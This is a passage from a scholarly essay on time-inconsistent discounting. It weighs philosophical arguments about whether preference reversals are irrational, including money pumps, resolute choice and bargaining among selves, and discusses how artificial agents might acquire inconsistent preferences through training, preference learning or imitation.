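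That argument works best for motives that conflict at one moment. Monday's self and Tuesday's self don't have to agree, because Monday's self can hope for one thing while Tuesday's self does another. The need for agreement comes from projects that take longer than one self lasts. The hyperbolic agent in Lamont and colleagues' simulation always planned to begin such a project at the next step but never did. Justin Snedegar, in *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017), argues that a theory of rationality needs at least one norm that extends over time, requiring people to fill in the details of their partial plans. But he also explores whether a norm about single moments could serve the same purpose.

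These differences explain why consistency is useful, but they don't show that inconsistency is irrational, and both Hedden and Parfit resist that inference. Hedden observes that an inflated opinion of one's talents may make one happier and more successful, but this doesn't make an accurate opinion irrational. Parfit, in *Rationality and Time* (1984), says that grief isn't irrational merely because it makes us unhappy. If an attitude is bad for us, this shows at most that we should try to change it.

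However, Hedden leaves open the possibility that an agent is irrational because it can't control its later selves, even if each of its decisions is right given what it can control. Miller and Yampolskiy's conclusion is about the rationality of the agent as well as its decisions. Hedden's argument supports them on the decisions, but it doesn't establish that an agent that can't carry out its own plans is fully rational.

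### Callender's case for the exponential standard

Many economists would object to the hyperbolic agent on different grounds. They hold that delaying two options equally should not change which one an agent prefers. They therefore treat this condition, called stationarity, and with it exponential discounting, as the rational standard.

In *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, Callender doubts that stationarity has much appeal by itself. Someone who doesn't want fish two days in a row may sensibly violate it, as may Schwarz's wine drinker.

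Callender therefore derives stationarity from two premises that he thinks are more plausible as requirements of reason. The first is that an agent's preferences should be time-invariant, because a position in time is not in itself a reason to value something more or less. The second is that they should be time-consistent, because others can exploit an agent whose preferences reverse. By Halevy's theorem, preferences with both properties must be stationary. Together with some standard axioms about preferences, which Peter Fishburn and Ariel Rubinstein set out in 1982, stationarity implies exponential discounting. Callender considers this the best argument anyone has made for the exponential standard, but he rejects both premises.

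Apart from his doubts about exploitation, Callender argues against time consistency on the grounds that people change. If a man explained that he had bought a bright orange car because he had wanted one ten years earlier, we would find him strange rather than rational. A defender of time consistency might reply that only a person's deepest preferences must stay the same. Callender used to like coffee ice cream best and now prefers chocolate, but he may always have preferred whichever flavour he would most enjoy. He answers that no experiment could test this standard, since we can always redescribe a change of mind so that some deeper preference stays fixed.

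The orange car is a weak objection to this kind of consistency. The man's tastes changed over ten years, and a sensible policy would have allowed for that, but the hyperbolic agent's enjoyment of the rewards does not change between Monday and Tuesday. The complaint about testing is also weaker for an artificial agent whose programmers wrote its discount function, because they can read the function.

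Callender takes a closer case from the economists Simone Galperti and Bruno Strulovici, who point out that people feel present consumption but only imagine future consumption. On Monday the agent imagines both rewards, and on Tuesday one of them is real. But if the real reward is better than the agent imagined, the agent has learned something new, and its change of mind is not a preference reversal. If the reward is just as the agent imagined, it is unclear why the agent should favour it for being real.

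Callender argues against time invariance by questioning the idea of a "pure" time preference, one with no further reason behind it. Everyone agrees that a person may discount the future because it is uncertain or because he will age. The rule against favouring one date over another is supposed to apply only to the preferences that remain once such reasons are removed. Callender grants that we can imagine removing them, but for creatures who grow old and die, he thinks the remaining preferences belong to a world so unlike ours that they give little guidance. He gives the example of a car he drove in his youth, which was so unreliable that he never filled the tank. The passage of time, he argues, always brings changes or risks, such as ageing or a breakdown, and these matter differently to different people.

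*Pure and Impure Time Preferences*, a published reply, examines this distinction using experiments on how people feel about past events. It argues that if attitudes to the past are purer than attitudes to the future, the evidence suggests that people's pure preferences vary more than researchers had thought. This evidence about people's actual preferences doesn't settle what they ought to prefer.

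Callender concludes that non-exponential discounting is often rational, and he mentions Sozou's unknown hazard rate among the reasons. This helps Miller and Yampolskiy less than it seems to, because an agent can give up time invariance and discount non-exponentially without ever reversing its preferences, as Sozou's agent does when it updates its beliefs. Defending a reversal requires rejecting time consistency, and Callender's examples against time consistency mostly involve changes in taste or circumstances. He allows that the exponential standard is correct when little changes between planning and acting, as when someone sets an alarm in the evening to get up for work the next day. The choice between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday is much more like the alarm example than the orange car example.

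### Whether any discounting is rational

The premise that position in time doesn't matter also counts against exponential discounting. An exponential agent with δ = 0.5 takes 16 on Tuesday over 30 on Wednesday only because the 30 comes a day later. Postponing both rewards equally never changes its ranking, but moving only one can. John Rawls, whom Callender quotes, held that it is not rational to care more or less about something just because it comes earlier or later. Taken literally, this view, which philosophers call temporal neutrality, requires an agent to weight every date equally unless uncertainty or some other reason justifies a difference.

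Greene, in *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, replies to Callender that discounting is impermissible, and proposes a discount rate of zero as the standard. He accepts that if discounting is permissible, non-exponential discounting is too. Callender (2023), in *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting*, derives stationarity from two premises that temporal neutrality suggests. The two papers are compatible because weighting every date equally is the limiting case of exponential discounting, with δ = 1.

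The case for neutrality about time is less simple than it looks. Parfit imagines a man called Proximus, who knows all the facts and often accepts a much worse pain to postpone it. Parfit says the best objection to Proximus is that a pain is no less painful for being further in the future. An impartial moralist can make this objection, but a person who puts his own interests first can't, because a pain is also no less painful for being someone else's.

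Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, replies that a self-interest theorist needs no special argument for treating persons and times differently. Parfit himself gives pain an importance that he wouldn't give to the smell of eucalyptus, and he offers no argument for doing so. He presumably thinks this difference is obvious, but then the dispute depends on intuition again.

Intuition doesn't consistently favour neutrality. Parfit imagines waking in hospital, unable to remember whether he had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday or is due to have one hour later today. Most people in his place would hope for the ten hours yesterday. If that is not irrational, the timing of a pain can matter, and the neutralist needs some other reason to condemn Proximus. Parfit rejects the explanation that we care less about the past because we can't affect it, since we still dread future pain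 when we know we can't avoid it. In *Rationality and Time Bias*, a survey of these arguments, Podgorski (2024) finds it surprisingly difficult to justify the common-sense view that only some ways of caring about time are rational.

If temporal neutrality is correct, Miller and Yampolskiy's argument fails because their definition of rationality is too permissive, not because they assess the agent at only one time. The hyperbolic agent would be wrong on Monday as well as on Tuesday, because although it rightly prefers the 30 on Monday, it wrongly counts it as only 10. The same criticism applies to every exponential agent with δ below 1, so neutrality gives no reason to think reversals are worse than steady impatience. Neutrality also brings back the problem of infinite totals for an agent that may live forever. A fixed cut-off date would avoid this, but a pain the day after it would then count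 for nothing, which is even more arbitrary than the line Parfit's man draws at twelve months.

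## Whether an agent that reverses its preferences can be exploited

Parfit and Hedden allow that an attitude can be bad for an agent without being irrational. The money-pump argument is meant to show that some attitudes are irrational because of the harm they do to the agent. A money pump is a series of trades, each of which the agent prefers to make, that leaves it with less than it started with. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells the original example from 1955, in which an academic chooses between three contracts. He prefers a full professorship to an associate one and an associate one to an assistant one, but he prefers the assistant post, which pays more, to the full professorship. The dean charges him $20 for each swap, and after three swaps he has his first contract back and is $60 poorer.

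That academic's preferences run in a circle at a single time. To apply the argument to preferences that reverse over time, we need four premises:

1. An agent that prefers one thing to another will pay some small price to swap.
2. In some possible series of offers, all of which it knows in advance, an agent whose preferences reverse will pay for something it could have kept for free.
3. It is irrational to do this knowingly.
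4. If certain preferences would force an agent to act irrationally in some possible situation, those preferences are irrational.

Because of the last premise, it doesn't matter how unlikely the agent is to meet such a trader. Gustafsson defends versions of all the premises except the second, which he replaces with claims about other kinds of preferences. In his cases the agent's preferences stay the same throughout.

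### Two trades and the reply from foresight

Suppose the hyperbolic agent is due to receive 16 on Tuesday. On Monday a trader offers to swap this for 30 on Wednesday, for an immediate payment of 1. The agent values the 16 at 8 and the 30 at 10, so it accepts, because 10 − 1 is more than 8. On Tuesday the trader offers to reverse the swap for 0.5. The agent now values the 30 at 15 and the 16 minus the payment at 15.5, so it accepts again. It receives the 16 it was originally due, but has paid the trader 1.5.

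This works on a naive agent, which expects on Monday to keep the 30. A sophisticated agent knows that it will swap back, so it sees the first trade as paying 1 to get 15.5 on Tuesday. On Monday, that is worth −1 + 15.5/2 = 6.75. Doing nothing is worth 8, so the agent refuses the first trade.

The two trades therefore exploit only an agent that wrongly predicts its own behaviour. Gustafsson argues that a convincing money pump can't depend on the trader knowing more than the agent, because losing to someone better informed needn't be a sign of irrationality. Here the trader knows what the naive agent will do on Tuesday, but the agent doesn't. If the agent pays 1.5 every week and never learns to expect the second trade, we can fairly call it irrational, but the fault is in its beliefs.

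### Trades that foresight does not prevent

Refusing the first trade protected the sophisticated agent only because the second offer depended on whether the agent accepted the first. *Rationality and Future Discounting* (Ahmed 2018) describes an agent, Alice, who gets the second offer whether or not she accepts the first. On Monday, Alice values a unit of well-being on Thursday at 0.8 of a unit on Wednesday, but on Tuesday she values it at only 0.2. She expects 60 units on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday.

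On Monday, a trader offers her 30 more units on Thursday in exchange for 20 on Wednesday. On Tuesday, the trader offers her 10 more on Wednesday in exchange for 40 on Thursday. The table shows how much Monday's self and Tuesday's self value each possible result, measured in Wednesday's units.

| Trades accepted | Wednesday and Thursday | Value on Monday | Value on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60 and 60 | 108 | 72 |
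| Monday's only | 40 and 90 | 112 | 58 |
| Tuesday's only | 70 and 20 | 86 | 74 |
| Both | 50 and 50 | 90 | 60 |

Tuesday's self accepts the second trade in either case, since 74 is more than 72 and 60 is more than 58. Monday's self foresees this, so it compares 90 with 86 and accepts the first trade. Alice ends up with 50 units on each day when she could have kept 60. Both selves think this is worse than refusing both trades, and the trader gains 10 units on each day without risk.

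Ahmed proves that a trader can exploit any agent that discounts by delay but not exponentially. The agent's exchange rate between utility on two dates changes as the dates approach, and the trader profits from the difference. On Monday, the hyperbolic agent will trade a unit of Tuesday's utility for anything over 1.5 units of Wednesday's. On Tuesday, it will give up to 2 units of Wednesday's utility to get one back. Suppose it is due to receive 16 units on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday. On Monday, it will trade 12 of Tuesday's units for 20 more on Wednesday. On Tuesday, it will trade 21 of Wednesday's units for 11 that day, which leaves it with 15 on Tuesday and 29 on Wednesday. A time-consistent agent has the same exchange rate on both days, so the trader cannot profit this way.

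The trades are in well-being, which nobody can lend. If they were in money, the credit markets that Miller and Yampolskiy describe would protect the agent. At 5 per cent interest a day, it could borrow 20 on Tuesday and repay 21 on Wednesday, so it would refuse an offer of 11.

A trader can also charge the agent before any trade takes place. In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) consider an agent that holds A and prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It can pay a small fee now to keep A and end the trading. If it refuses, the trader will offer it B and, if it refuses that, C. The agent foresees that it would choose C over A at the last step, so it would take B at the step before. Since it prefers keeping A and paying the fee to having B, it pays at once. The agent's first choice ends the series, so the argument doesn't have to assume that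 the agent would still trust its own rationality after choosing irrationally.

The same scheme works on an agent whose preferences reverse. Suppose the hyperbolic agent already has a claim to the 30 on Wednesday, and a trader plans to offer it 16 for that claim on Tuesday. On Monday, the trader offers to drop this plan for a payment of 1. Monday's self would give up as much as 2 to be sure of the 30, so it pays, although the agent could have kept the 30 for free by refusing both offers. This is less clearly a mistake than Alice's loss, because Tuesday's self would have wanted the 16. Monday's self paid a price it found acceptable to stop Tuesday's self from selling the claim, and the only odd feature is that the trader who sold this commitment was also the source of the temptation.

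### A loss without a trader

Inconsistent agents can also lose out when nobody is trying to exploit them. Suppose that in each of three periods an agent may pay 1 to receive 1.5 in the next period, and that it counts all future payoffs at half their value. In each period, it values paying at −1 + 1.5/2 = −0.25, so it never pays and gets nothing. The table shows what would happen if it paid in all three periods.

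| Period | Received less paid | Value from that period on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 + (0.5 + 0.5 + 1.5)/2 = 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 + (0.5 + 1.5)/2 = 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 + 1.5/2 = 1.25 |
| 4 | 1.5 | No choice to make |

Every self would be better off if they all paid. The first self loses 0.25 on its own payment but would gain 0.25 from each of the next two, because their costs and benefits both lie in the future, and it halves both. With only one later payment, the first self would break even, so the example needs three periods.

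An exponential agent with δ = 0.5 would also refuse every time. But its first self values the plan of paying in all three periods at about −0.44, so it is content with never paying.

The inconsistent selves face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by refusing, whatever the others do, but they all do worse if all refuse than if all pay. Alice's two selves face the same dilemma, as the four rows of her table show. Unlike the prisoners, the selves choose in turn, but this doesn't help them. By the time the third self chooses, it has already received any benefit from the second self's payment, and no later self can reward it for paying.

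By the standard in *Money-Pump Arguments*, this agent is not exploited, since it only forgoes a gain. Gustafsson does not treat forgoing a sure benefit as a sign of irrationality, because some clearly rational agents can't avoid it. For example, an agent might face an endless series of offers, each of which adds to its money, but end up poorer than it began if it accepts them all. Wherever it stops, it could have had more. Gustafsson's reasoning seems right for the endless series, where no stopping point is best, but it is less persuasive here, because the agent has only three choices and every self agrees that paying three times is better than never paying.

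### Keeping to the plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed that an agent could avoid such losses by resolute choice. A resolute Alice would plan on Monday to refuse both trades, and would refuse the second on Tuesday even though she would by then prefer to accept it. In the three-period case, each self would pay because that was the plan.

One objection to following a plan the agent no longer prefers is that it is irrational for an agent to act against its preference at the moment of choice. Gustafsson argues that the description of an outcome should include everything the agent cares about. An agent that has taken all of this into account and still prefers to depart from the plan has no reason left to follow it.

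A defender of resolute choice can reply that the third self gets 1.25 if everyone follows the plan and would have got nothing without it. Gustafsson answers that this was a good reason to adopt the plan, but is no longer a reason to follow it in the third period, because the third self already has the 1.5 and can keep all of it by refusing to pay. *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) takes a similar view. It accepts that nobody can exploit a resolute agent, but argues that rationality doesn't require resoluteness, because rationality applies to individual actions and not to a whole course of action.

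The two sides disagree about whether a rational agent should compare how well it does overall or only how well it does from the current step on. Resolute agents do better overall, but an agent that departs from the plan at the last step does better from there on, so neither side can settle the disagreement by pointing to the results.

Even if the defender is right, the reply justifies a plan only to selves that gain from it. On Tuesday, the agent choosing between 16 and 30 values the result of sticking to Monday's plan at 15. Without a plan it would have had 16, so the plan leaves it worse off by its own valuation. McClennen's approach therefore has a good answer to Alice's problem but a much weaker one to the original reversal.

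Gustafsson considers several ways of being resolute that don't require the agent to act against its preferences:

- The agent could change its preferences when it adopts a plan, so that on Tuesday it really does prefer to wait. Gustafsson replies that this concedes the argument, since the agent escapes only by giving up the preferences it was supposed to be defending.
- Adopting a plan could make the agent unable to depart from it. Gustafsson finds this implausible as an account of people, who can still break their plans. An artificial agent could work this way, but then adopting a plan is a kind of commitment. It is an extra option that the original problem didn't contain, and one that might have a cost.
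- The agent could value keeping to its plans, or not being exploited, for its own sake. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational. The mere fact of having made a plan gives no reason to follow it, and what the agent could have kept earlier is a sunk cost.
- The agent could follow its plan only when it doesn't prefer to depart. This is no help here, because Tuesday's self does prefer to depart.

His case against valuing a plan for its own sake depends on restricting what a rational agent may want, as he acknowledges. Miller and Yampolskiy can't use that restriction, because their definition of rationality hardly limits what an agent may want. Under their definition, an agent can care about keeping its plans as much as about anything else. If it cares enough, it prefers to keep them, so keeping them doesn't go against its preferences.

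### Bargaining among selves

In *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict "Eyes Open" Self-Control*, the psychiatrist George Ainslie (2012) argues that a good theory of self-control must explain how a person can resist temptation while paying full attention to it and choosing what looks best at the time. He describes a person as a population of selves that bargain with one another over time, where each self sees its own choice as a precedent for similar choices later.

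Suppose that every Tuesday the agent chooses between 16 now and 30 tomorrow. If it considers only this Tuesday, it prefers the 16, by 16 to 15. But if it expects to do next week whatever it does today, it must add 16/8 = 2 to the value of taking the 16 and 30/9 = 3.33 to the value of waiting. Waiting is then worth more, by 18.33 to 18. The agent waits because it prefers to, so the objection to resolute choice doesn't apply. An exponential agent with δ = 0.5 would still take the 16, because the 16 is worth more by the same proportion in every round.

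Ainslie claims that pure hyperbolic curves predict this kind of self-control in detail and that quasi-hyperbolic curves have difficulty with it. Adding up the rewards from later rounds can't fully explain that difference, since doing so favors waiting under both kinds of curve. In a quasi-hyperbolic example with β = 0.5 and δ = 1, including next week's choice makes waiting the better option, with a total value of 30 against 24.

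Today's choice can affect next week's because people have to predict their own behaviour, and what they have just done is some of the best evidence they have. If they give in today, they have less reason to expect to hold out later, and so less reason to hold out next time. Ainslie suggests in *Recursive Self-Prediction* that self-control can develop from the bottom up through processes like this, without a separate faculty of will.

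Such a bargain can fail if the agent decides that today is an exception and so sets no precedent. It also fails if everyone knows which period will be the last. In the three-period case, the third self has no later self to influence, so it refuses. The second self knows that its choice can't change this, so it refuses too, and the first self refuses for the same reason. If there were no known last period, and each self expected one refusal to end the payments, paying would cost a self 0.25 and preserve later payments worth 0.25 each, so it would be worthwhile if at least two later payments depended on it. But if each self expected the others to refuse anyway, it would have no reason to start paying.

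### One policy for every self

Another approach is to choose a single policy for all the selves at once. In functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, an agent chooses as if it were deciding the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure is used. The three selves in the example all use the same procedure and discount in the same way. If the procedure outputs "pay", they get 0.25, 1.5 and 1.25, and if it outputs "refuse", they get nothing, so it should output "pay". Unlike Ainslie's bargain, this approach doesn't require later selves to notice what earlier ones did, and it doesn't unravel from the last period.

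The third self is still a problem. It knows that it has received the 1.5, and if it takes this as settled, it does better by refusing to pay. It will pay only if the theory requires it to follow the policy that would have been best to adopt before it knew what the second self had done. Updateless variants of the theory require this. But following such a policy is close to what a resolute agent does, and someone who thinks that rationality is local will object to both for the same reason.

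Choosing a policy for all the selves also requires a way to rank policies. This is easy in the three-period case, because every self prefers universal payment to universal refusal. But in the choice between 16 and 30, Monday's self ranks waiting first and Tuesday's self ranks it second. If the agent always uses the first self's weights, it is in effect discounting by date. If it also counts the preferences of Tuesday's self, it needs a rule for settling disagreements between selves, which a theory about choosing policies doesn't supply.

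### A cost or a defect of reason

Ahmed uses exploitability to argue against Parfit's proposed justification for discounting. Parfit suggested that a person can rationally care less about their distant future because fewer psychological connections, such as memories and character traits, link them to the person they will be then. Ahmed supposes that each connection has a constant chance of breaking, but that some kinds break faster than others. In his deliberately extreme example, a person loses half of their remaining memories and a fifth of their remaining character traits each day, and the two kinds count equally. After one, two and three days, 65, 44.5 and about 32 per cent of the original connections remain. The share that survives each day therefore rises, from 65 per cent on the first day to 68 per cent on the second and 72 per cent on the third.

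The rate of loss slows because the remaining connections are increasingly the durable ones. This is the same averaging effect that made a group of exponential discounters non-exponential. The person also forms new connections, so they discount in the same way from each new day, and their preferences can reverse. Parfit thought that overall psychological continuity mattered as well as the number of connections. Ahmed shows that giving continuity a fixed weight doesn't help, since it only adds something that never decays. He concludes that Parfit's reasons support a kind of discounting that is open to exploitation and therefore arguably irrational.

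A person could avoid exploitation by discounting hyperbolically by date, which would make her more patient as she ages. But Ahmed asks why the length of her past should affect how much she now cares about next week. On Parfit's account it shouldn't, because she may be as closely connected at 60 to her self a week later as she was at 30.

This is a good objection to the escape, but it also weakens the charge of irrationality. If connections are what give Alice reason to care about her future, her reasons on Monday differ from her reasons on Tuesday, and each self is right to follow its own. Ahmed's trades then show that two selves with different reasons can both lose when they can't make a binding agreement. We can conclude that their reasons were bad only if we already think that good reasons couldn't lead to such a loss.

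Hedden compared these cases with the prisoner's dilemma to block that inference, but Gustafsson rejects the comparison for his own cases. Prisoners get into trouble because they want different things, whereas the selves in his money pumps all have the same preferences. They also act in sequence and know what the earlier ones have done, so they should be able to coordinate. His argument is convincing for the academic with three contracts, but it doesn't apply to Alice, whose selves disagree about how much Thursday is worth.

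Gustafsson has another argument that might apply to Alice. Some critics say that an exploited agent did nothing wrong, because it had no way of making its later selves follow the better plan. Gustafsson replies that the criticism is of the structure of the agent's preferences, which put the better plan out of reach. The academic has all his circular preferences at once, so there is a single self to criticize. But the structure that causes Alice's loss exists only when we combine her Monday and Tuesday preferences, so no single self has it. Calling that structure a defect assumes that rationality requires the two sets of preferences to fit, and a money pump that relies on this assumption can't establish it.

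Alice's loss also depends on her circumstances. If she could commit on Monday to refusing the second trade, without giving anything up to do so, she would make that commitment and accept the first trade. With the same preferences, she would then end up with 40 and 90 units, and the trader would have given up 30 units to get 20. This won't persuade someone who thinks one possible case of exploitation is enough to show that a set of preferences is mistaken. But it fits better with the view that preference reversals are harmful to an agent that can't commit itself than with the view that they are mistaken.

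For a sophisticated agent, exploitability seems to be a practical disadvantage rather than a defect of reason, unless there is an independent argument that rationality requires consistency over time. The losses can still be large, because a trader who knows the agent's discount function can collect the margin every time the agent has something to trade. If that function is written in a program, the trader can read it directly.

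## How an artificial agent could come to have such preferences

An agent can have a discount function that nobody wrote into its program. According to Miller and Yampolskiy, an AGI's preferences could emerge unpredictably from its code, its builders could take them from human brains, or its programmers could choose them. They think unplanned preferences would "almost certainly" be inconsistent, and preferences taken from people could be inconsistent too. They urge programmers who have a choice to pick consistent preferences.

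### The counting argument

Miller and Yampolskiy are nearly certain that an agent would have time-inconsistent preferences if nobody planned how it discounts the future. They reason that most ways of discounting are inconsistent, but this is true only of discounting based on delay. Even then, their argument needs a probability for each discount function as well as a count of the functions.

Suppose an agent cares only about today and the next two days, and gives them weights of 1, a and b, where a is at most 1 and b is at most a. Each possible agent is a point in a triangle, and those that discount exponentially lie on the curve b = a². A curve has no area, so if the agent is equally likely to be any point in the triangle, the chance that it discounts exactly exponentially is zero.

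But the same calculation gives an unplanned agent no chance of being exactly hyperbolic, because the hyperbolic functions form a curve too. The argument shows only that such an agent is unlikely to fit any formula exactly, not how far from consistent it will be.

An agent that gives rewards today, tomorrow and the day after weights of 1, 0.9 and 0.8 is inconsistent, because an exponential agent's third weight would be 0.81. Suppose it can have a reward of X on one day or 100 the day after. A day in advance, it prefers X if X is more than 88.9. When X is due, it prefers X if X is more than 90, so its preference reverses only if X is between 88.9 and 90. For the hyperbolic agent with weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, the range is 50 to 66.7. A count of inconsistent functions includes both agents equally, so it doesn't measure how large an agent's inconsistencies are likely to be. Even slight ones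 can add up over a long task, as the examples of endless postponement showed.

### What training favours

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its policy to get more reward. Most methods assume exponential discounting because it makes the value of a situation easy to calculate. That value is the immediate reward plus the discount factor δ times the value of the next situation, a rule known as a Bellman equation.

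Ko and Huh (2026) argue in *Beyond the Bellman Recursion* that the rule works because exponential discounting has two properties. The weight on a long delay is the product of the weights on its parts, and each part has the same weight whenever it occurs. If either property fails, the standard methods no longer work. An agent that learns by these methods therefore has a training objective that discounts exponentially, and the counting argument assigns zero probability to that curve.

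The agent may still acquire preferences that differ from its training objective, but training should discourage any reversal that lowers its reward. The agent that bought a gym membership and then went home ended with −1, but would have had 0 if it had gone home at the start. Buying and then quitting is never the best policy, whatever δ the developers use.

This pressure applies only to situations that arise in training. Natural selection also favours animals that do well overall, yet it produced pigeons and people whose preferences reverse. If Dasgupta and Maskin are right, the reversals happen because an urge that suits typical conditions works badly in unusual ones. A trained agent could learn a similar rule of thumb. That seems a better reason to expect unplanned inconsistency than the number of possible discount functions.

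Limited foresight is another possible cause. A fixed look-ahead can result from a limit on computing power, without anyone choosing it as a preference.

The 2017 simulation by Lamont and colleagues shows a mild version of this. Its exponential agents searched only ten steps ahead. The patient ones always worked towards the large reward, but their recorded plans sometimes ended with several steps of collecting small rewards, because the next large reward lay beyond the tenth step. Because of this distortion, the researchers compared each action only with the plan made one step earlier, so an action that passed their test could still depart from an older plan.

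### What a person's choices reveal

An AI that gets its preferences from people has to infer them from what people say or do. Inverse reinforcement learning uses a person's choices to infer a reward function, the rule that scores what happens. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which concerns systems that must act in their users' interests, notes that such a learner must either assume the person's discount rate or estimate it. It adds that time inconsistency frustrates attempts to learn the person's "true" objective.

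Skalse and Abate prove that some of this difficulty would remain even with unlimited data. To see why, suppose a learner in the gym example watches a naive person with weights of 1/(1+t) buy a membership and then go home. The table gives two reward functions that would explain this behavior.

| | Wants to exercise but gives in | Likes the membership but not the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for buying | −1 | 1 |
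| Reward for exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Reward from the benefits | 30 | 0 |
| Value of buying, as the person sees it at the start | −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 | 1 |
| Value of exercising, once the person has bought | −16 + 30/2 = −1 | −1 |
| Best plan by the weights at the start | Buy and exercise | Buy and go home |

Going home is worth 0 at both points in both cases. Skalse and Abate assume that people choose better options more often but not always, with probabilities that depend on the differences in value. These differences are the same in both columns, so the two people would make the same mistakes equally often. The learner could not tell them apart, however many of these choices it observed. Yet an AI meant to help them should encourage one to exercise and leave the other alone.

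Skalse and Abate's general result concerns a person and an agent that will act on a reward function learned from the person's choices. If the two weight a one-step delay differently, then in nearly every environment the person's choices are consistent with at least two reward functions that would lead the agent to behave differently. This is true even if both discount exponentially but with different values of δ, so the problem isn't limited to inconsistent people. When the person discounts exponentially, the agent can avoid the problem by using the same δ. But when the person is hyperbolic and naive, copying their initial weights and sticking to them may not help, because the two columns of the table still lead to different plans.

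Evidence from other situations can reduce the ambiguity. For example, if the person also paid a trainer to make them turn up, the interpretation in the first column would look more likely.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) makes progress by assigning probabilities to different explanations in advance. Its program takes as input the route someone walks through a small map to a place to eat. From that route, it calculates how probable each of many possible walkers is. The walkers differ in their tastes, their beliefs about which places are open, how steeply they discount, whether they are naive or sophisticated, and how randomly they act.

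A naive walker may set off for a vegetarian café, pass a doughnut shop and go in. A sophisticated walker with similar tastes takes a longer route that avoids the shop. In one test, the walker ended up at a doughnut shop on two outings and took the longer route to the café on a third. A program that assumes consistent preferences infers that the walker prefers doughnuts and that the café trip was a random error. Evans and colleagues' program, which allows for inconsistent preferences, gives a probability of 0.59 that the walker prefers the café.

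Evans and colleagues also asked 50 people, and 54 per cent thought the walker preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so the result is compatible with an even split, although Evans and colleagues present it as agreement with the program. In another experiment, people who knew nothing about the walker's past or beliefs explained a single outing. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation, and the program ranked the explanations similarly. Temptation explains the route only if the walker likes the café enough to set out for it but not enough to get past the doughnuts, which is a narrow range. Other evidence is therefore needed before inconsistency becomes the favoured explanation, both for people and in the program's ranking.

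### Whether the AI would inherit the inconsistency

An AI can learn about inconsistent people without becoming inconsistent. *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (2022) pairs a machine that discounts exponentially, with δ = 0.95, with a simulated human who discounts hyperbolically, at a rate the machine has to infer. Simulated humans who discount steeply follow an inconsistent route, and those who discount gently agree with the machine. If such a machine misjudged what its partner wanted, it would pursue the wrong goal, but its own preferences would remain consistent over time.

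An AI that imitates people's choices is more likely to inherit their preference reversals. If it copied someone who buys gym memberships and then doesn't go, it would do the same. Miller and Yampolskiy's claim about preferences taken from people is therefore plausible for an AI that learns by imitation, as language models partly do, or for one that adopts people's discounting along with their tastes. The claim doesn't follow merely from an AI having learned what people like.

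*Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* suggests that an AI adviser could usefully correct a user's inconsistencies. The adviser would need to decide whether the user was mistaken in buying the membership or in going home, and the user's choices don't show which.

Miller and Yampolskiy also mention an AGI that adopts "some combination of human preferences". If it recalculates the average of its users' weights for each delay every day, it will be inconsistent even if every user discounts exponentially, as the earlier examples of groups showed. Averaging can also mislead a learner that studies people's preferences without adopting them. If it estimates one average set of weights for a mixture of patient and impatient users who all discount exponentially, it may conclude that the typical user reverses their preferences when none of them does. Averaging doesn't explain all human inconsistency,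 since Myerson and Green found hyperbola-like curves in individuals, but a learner would need separate data on each person to know how much it explains.

### An agent that always planned to start at the next step

Programmers have also built inconsistent agents deliberately. Lamont and colleagues used AIμ, a theoretical agent that knows exactly how its environment works, so that uncertainty couldn't explain its behaviour. In their 200-step simulation, an agent that always took the small reward of 4 collected 792, and one that always followed the six-step route to a reward of 1,000 collected 33,000.

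The hyperbolic agents used weights of 1/(1+kt), with values of k from 1 to 3. The agent that kept planning to begin the long route at the next step had k = 1.8 and finished with 792.

Theory predicts this behaviour in a naive hyperbolic agent, but the published formula doesn't predict it at this setting. If the agent starts the route at once, the 1,000 arrives five steps later and, with k = 1.8, is worth 1000/10 = 100. If the agent first takes a 4, the plan is worth 4 + 1000/11.8, or about 89. Small rewards after the route add about 1 to each total, so the formula predicts that the agent will start immediately. At every setting tested, the 1,000 was worth at least 62 and ten small rewards together were worth no more than 12.

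The formula does predict procrastination when k is above about 8. With k = 9, for example, starting now is worth 22.0 and starting at the next step is worth 22.3. The agent would then make the plan the researchers reported.

The two published versions of the paper also differ on the other settings. The full version describes the agents as short-sighted when k is below 1.8 and far-sighted when it is above, which is backwards, since a larger k means steeper discounting. The shorter version, which Lamont and colleagues published in conference proceedings, reverses the labels but gives the same formula, so the discrepancy in size remains.

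Other agents in the simulation also undervalued the large reward. The exponential agent with δ = 0.4 took the small rewards, although by the formula they were worth 6.7 and the large one 10.2. An agent with power discounting, whose weights fall with its age, took small rewards for about 100 steps before switching to the long route. By the formula, it should have taken the long route from the first step, when the reward of 1,000 was worth about 164.

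Some of the results look as if the agents valued the 1,000 at about 230. At that value, the hyperbolic agent would start the route with k = 1.6 and put it off with k = 1.8. The exponential agent with δ = 0.5 would be nearly indifferent, and in the simulation it wavered between the two policies. One possible cause is the agents' search method. It estimates an action's value from simulated futures, and many of these may leave the route too early. This can't be the whole explanation, because the hyperbolic agent would then put off the route at the higher settings too, where the conference version reports no inconsistent plans, and the agent with power discounting would still have started at once.

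Neither version explains the mismatch, so although the experiment illustrates procrastination well, it is poor evidence about how steeply an agent must discount before it procrastinates.

### Hyperbolic discounting in game-playing programs

*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) applied hyperbolic discounting to programs that learn to play video games. An average of exponential functions can be a hyperbola, so the program learned the value of each action under several exponential discount factors at once and combined these values into an approximate hyperbolic value. It could therefore still use the standard learning methods.

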